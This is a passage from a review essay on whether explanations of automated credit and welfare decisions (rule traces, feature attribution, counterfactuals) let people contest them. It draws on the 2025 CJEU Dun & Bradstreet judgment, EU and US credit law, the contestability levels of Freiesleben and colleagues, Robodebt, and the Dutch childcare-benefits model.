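Hardly any of this research tests explanations derived from logic or ontologies on the people a decision affects, a gap Stan and colleagues also note in their review. Most participants in the experiments above judged strangers or imagined themselves in someone else's place. None received a solver's sufficient reasons, or a derivation from an ontology, for a decision about their own application.

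Researchers could ask people to apply for a mock loan with their own details, then deliberately misrecord one fact in half of the applications. Some applicants would get sufficient reasons, some SHAP scores and some no explanation. The researchers could then compare how often each group contested the wrong refusals and the correct ones.

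## Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

Several laws give people a right to an explanation, partly so that they can contest a decision. The laws differ in what a bank or public body has to explain, and none specifies a technique for explaining it.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had classed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision it was meant to explain.

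A Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision means in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice answered that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let them contest the result.

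The words "actually applied" in this judgment in effect require explanations to be faithful to the model. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an older complaint, repeated in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), that legal rights to explanation do not require faithfulness.

A faithful explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the Court ruled out sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A complete rule trace could fail for the same reason. The bank's three-condition loan rule would probably pass, but someone would have to shorten a derivation with hundreds of steps, and could leave out the step that mattered.

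The Court was more favourable to counterfactuals, suggesting that a national court could be satisfied if the agency told CK how far different data would have changed her result. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also thinks counterfactuals might suit the ruling. The Court did not discuss feature attribution. "Equal weighting" was a crude attribution, and an Austrian court had already found it insufficient. A chart of SHAP scores would be more precise, but it could still give a decisive fact a score of zero, as SHAP did for the honours student.

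CK also needed a way to check what the agency told her. An expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could test the explanation for consistency. The Court did not require this. People can check their personal data under a separate right of access, but the judgment does not give them a way to verify that the explanation matches the procedure.

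If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. This could help with verification, because an authority that has the model can change one fact and rerun it, or give the model's formulas to a solver.

Before the judgment, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They concluded that each area requires explanations to have different properties and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area, especially for correctness.

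### Duties on lenders and other decision makers

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court reads "decision" broadly for credit scores. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, is wider in this respect because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review.

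Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person or organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and public benefits. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe it as an explicit right to an explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing a credit score, an accurate explanation of the score meets only part of this requirement.

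The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so postponing those rules could leave it with little to apply to in the meantime.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. For scoring systems, the commentary allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of other applicants. This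 is a simple form of feature attribution and has a similar weakness, because an applicant can score far below average on a factor that made no difference to the refusal.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty, and that they may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it is inaccurate. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

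The table gives a reading of how each kind of explanation would fare under these duties.

| Duty | Rule trace | Feature attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, since the 2025 judgment | Enough if short and intelligible | Doubtful alone, because it omits the procedure | Can be enough if the national court agrees |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A good start, but the risks and effects of the processing must be added | Covers part of the logic | Covers the effect of some data, but not the logic |
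| AI Act, Article 86 | Covers the system, but not what a person did with its output | Same limitation | Same limitation |
| US credit law | Enough if it leads to a short list of actual reasons | The closest fit, if accurate | Useful advice, but the reasons are still required |

A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) recommends that the UK adopt a similar duty for every refusal of credit, whether a person or a machine decides. It argues that lenders will be less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. This works only if lenders cannot replace the real reason with a more respectable one. The rule-based credit prototype may have made such a substitution for an applicant whose foreign-worker status LIME ranked as the most important factor.

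### Errors that may belong to somebody else's case

Even an accurate explanation may not show that a decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestability from recourse. If someone is refused a loan, recourse means treating the refusal as correct and telling them what to change to get a loan next time, while contestability starts from the possibility that the refusal was a mistake.

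They define a mistake by the bank's own standards. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an applicant with features *x* will repay, and let τ be the probability above which the bank wants to lend. The model only estimates *p*(*x*), and the bank may have the wrong *x*. This gives four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for a challenge to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
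|---|---|---|
| Normative | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic | The applicant's true features put *p*(*x*) above τ, but the bank refused | Incorrect feature values, disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision is wrong by that standard for the applicant or someone similar | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
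| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is wrong for the applicant or someone similar | A LIME score that conflicts with a sound expectation |

Only the first two levels establish that the bank made a mistake about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can support the lower two levels, but their counterexamples show that this evidence may not support the higher ones.

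In one of their examples, from the German credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more should help. LIME showed the same pattern, with a positive score for the size of the loan.

Even if everyone agrees that such similar applications deserve the same decision, the explanation does not show which of the two decisions was wrong. The bank could answer that it should have refused both.

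To make this precise with a simpler example, suppose a single number between 0 and 1 summarises an applicant's finances and equals their true chance of repayment. The bank wants to lend to applicants whose chance is above 50%. Its faulty model doubles the number for people below 0.5 and doubles the distance from 1 for everyone else.

| | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
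|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| Someone similar | 26% | 52% | refuse | approve |

The applicant learns that slightly better finances would have led to approval. She is right that the two cases deserve the same treatment, and right that the model has made an error, but the error benefited the other person. (The paper puts the similar person at 25%, whom its own formula would refuse, but 26% makes the point.)

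LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If someone's true chance of repaying is 60%, this model estimates 80%, and its estimate falls as their finances improve. LIME would correctly reveal this fault. But similar applicants all still get loans, and should, so the fault causes no wrong decisions among them.

The tree in the 38-mark example was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. A bank that tests its models properly should produce fewer such absurdities.

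Anchors can conflict with what Freiesleben and colleagues call a reason rule, which specifies conditions that are enough for a decision. In the small model, an Anchor would show that anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan, while a sound reason rule requires refusing anyone below 0.5. The conflict reveals wrong approvals between 0.25 and 0.5, but the model was right to approve someone at 0.55.

However, reason rules offer a stronger challenge than this example suggests. If the applicant *herself* meets a correct rule that is enough for approval, the refusal was wrong, and she can prove it without an Anchor. Such rules are rare in lending, because nobody can list conditions that guarantee repayment, but they are normal in welfare law. A pensioner who meets all six conditions of the hospital-visiting benefit can prove her entitlement from the conditions and her records. An explanation helps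 her by identifying the condition the office thinks she failed, so she knows which record to bring.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision.

The first is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different results for the same applicant. A bank's choice of model depends partly on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training. Suppose the bank repeats its whole procedure 100 times, and 60 of the resulting models produce a refusal while 40 produce an approval. If approval is correct, 60 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

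This is a good reason for a review, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models agree with it. The measure can also understate a strong case. If 90 of the 100 models approve an applicant and the bank used one of the ten that refuse her, the guaranteed chance of error is only 10%, because the formula takes the smaller share. A more useful figure for her is the share of models that disagree with the decision she received, which here is 90%. Even complete agreement would not prove the bank right, because models trained on the same biased data can all make the same mistake.

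A reasoner with fixed rules has this problem in a different form. Two reasonable translations of a statute into logic can give different results for the same claimant, as two definitions of causation did for the factories that polluted a lake.

The second kind is incorrect feature values. A bank may have attached a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the applicant proves the mistake and the model approves her with the corrected record, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to show applicants the data it used and let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. A bank that uses a reasoner could do the first of these by printing the encoded facts in the refusal letter.

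The third kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts that the system did not take into account. If a detector flags a student's essay for cheating, the student can produce handwritten notes and dated drafts. The flag may be the best possible conclusion from the finished essay alone and still be wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence with a theorem that, with optimal predictions, taking more information into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, this holds in general only for a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and 100 applicants each appear to have an 85% chance. The bank approves all of them, and on average 15 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 95% chance and 50 with a 75% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, of whom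 37.5 would have repaid on average, and still expects 2.5 defaults in the first. The expected number of wrong decisions has risen from 15 to 40.

The conclusion can still hold if we count costs. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer. More evidence then lowers the total cost from 60 units to 47.5. This helps the bank by its own standards, but some applicants who would have repaid lose their loans because of the added evidence.

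Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The GDPR gives people a right to express their point of view on an automated decision, which could include submitting new facts. Under the GDPR, companies should also correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The Court's remark about varying a person's data somewhat supports letting applicants query the model. The judgment does not mention a right to learn how 100 other models would have decided, which would go much further. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this could be expensive, but question whether a company that cannot support a proper challenge should automate the decision at all.

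### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The 38-mark counterfactual might well meet that standard, even though it could not settle who was wrongly treated.

Their best case for counterfactuals is discrimination. An applicant might learn, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." The decision's dependence on her race is itself the wrong she is complaining about, so she does not need to prove that she would have done the job well or that the model is inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical objections, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

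This case also counts against the argument in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that no post-hoc explanation can properly support a challenge, because nothing formally ties the explanation to how the system reached its decision. A counterfactual is post hoc, but if it comes from running the deployed model, it is a true statement about how that model treats the applicant.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer rejects Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is another year of experience, but being white would also have been enough. If the employer mentions only the experience, the explanation is true but hides the discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest change.

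The relevant change may also involve several features. A company might reject a woman who is not white, and would still have rejected her if only her sex or only her race were different, but would have accepted her as a white man. With five yes-or-no protected features, there are 31 combinations to check, and each additional feature roughly doubles the number. A solver is useful here because Darwiche and Hirth's test covers every combination without listing them one by one.

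Direct discrimination is still easier to challenge than other cases. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help show his work was unaffected, but another applicant given the same counterfactual explanation might not have such evidence.

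In a medical example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. That pattern does not apply to Yaojun because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes excess iron. His diagnosis is what they call overruling evidence. He could tell from the counterfactual that this evidence was worth bringing, although the counterfactual did not prove the prediction wrong.

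Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find clerical errors. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have led to approval, she would spot the mistake, because she knows her ratio is already that low. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have led to approval, which would not reveal the error. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

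Huang and Grote recommend letting people ask the model their own questions, but only a limited number, because unlimited answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Applicants may not know what to ask. Behm, for example, knew about his disorder but might not have connected it with the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their questions. Górski gives another reason for such help, citing research in which people were unsure how to interpret LIME and SHAP explanations, and in which tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with.

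### Robodebt: a simple rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation simple enough for anyone to follow. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not provide detailed evidence of their earnings, the scheme could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income in every fortnight.

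Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and demand money back, although she owed nothing.

By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

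A rule trace would have exposed the error: "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed that you earned this amount every fortnight." Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could have seen why the debt was wrong, and a lawyer could have compared the sentence with the statute. An attribution would have been much less useful, because it would have identified annual income as the main influence without showing the division. A counterfactual might have been "You would have had no debt if your annual income had been lower", which also leaves out the averaging.

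But the people running the scheme already knew how it worked. The Royal Commission heard that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2017, a tribunal member set aside debts based on averaging, and the department neither appealed nor stopped using the method. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so one claimant's win did little to help others. Many people also had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt that the government should have had to prove.

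A reasoner would not necessarily have done better. If its programmers had encoded the average as income, it would have validly derived an unlawful debt. If they had encoded the law correctly and treated missing fortnightly earnings as unknown, it could not have derived the debt. The protection would have come from lawyers checking the rule before anyone used it. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear way to seek a review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could have found this flaw without relying on 433,000 individual challenges.

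### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score childcare benefit applications and pick out risky ones for staff to examine. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

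A faithful explanation of the scores could have revealed the problem much earlier. The authority could have changed only the nationality on an application and run the model again. If that moved the application into the group that staff examined, the selection was biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. An accurate attribution would also have listed nationality as an influence, though with the limits described earlier. Neither method would have been enough to detect proxies for nationality.

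Parents would have needed to know the model existed to ask about it. The GDPR's right to an explanation might not have helped, because staff examined the applications after the model had selected them. Article 86 of the AI Act fits this arrangement better because it covers a system's role in a decision that a person makes.

The model also accounts for only part of the harm. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, a report on how the authorities had treated parents accused of fraud. For years, the tax authority had taken an all-or-nothing approach. Parents who could not show they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could be required to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. The country's highest administrative court supported this strict interpretation of the law until October 2019.

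Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefits and could not account for €200 of her own contribution. She could have learned from an explanation of the risk score that her nationality had led to the check, which might have supported a complaint of discrimination. An accurate explanation of the repayment would have been that she had to return the full €10,000 because of the missing €200. That would have given her little basis for an appeal while the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule.
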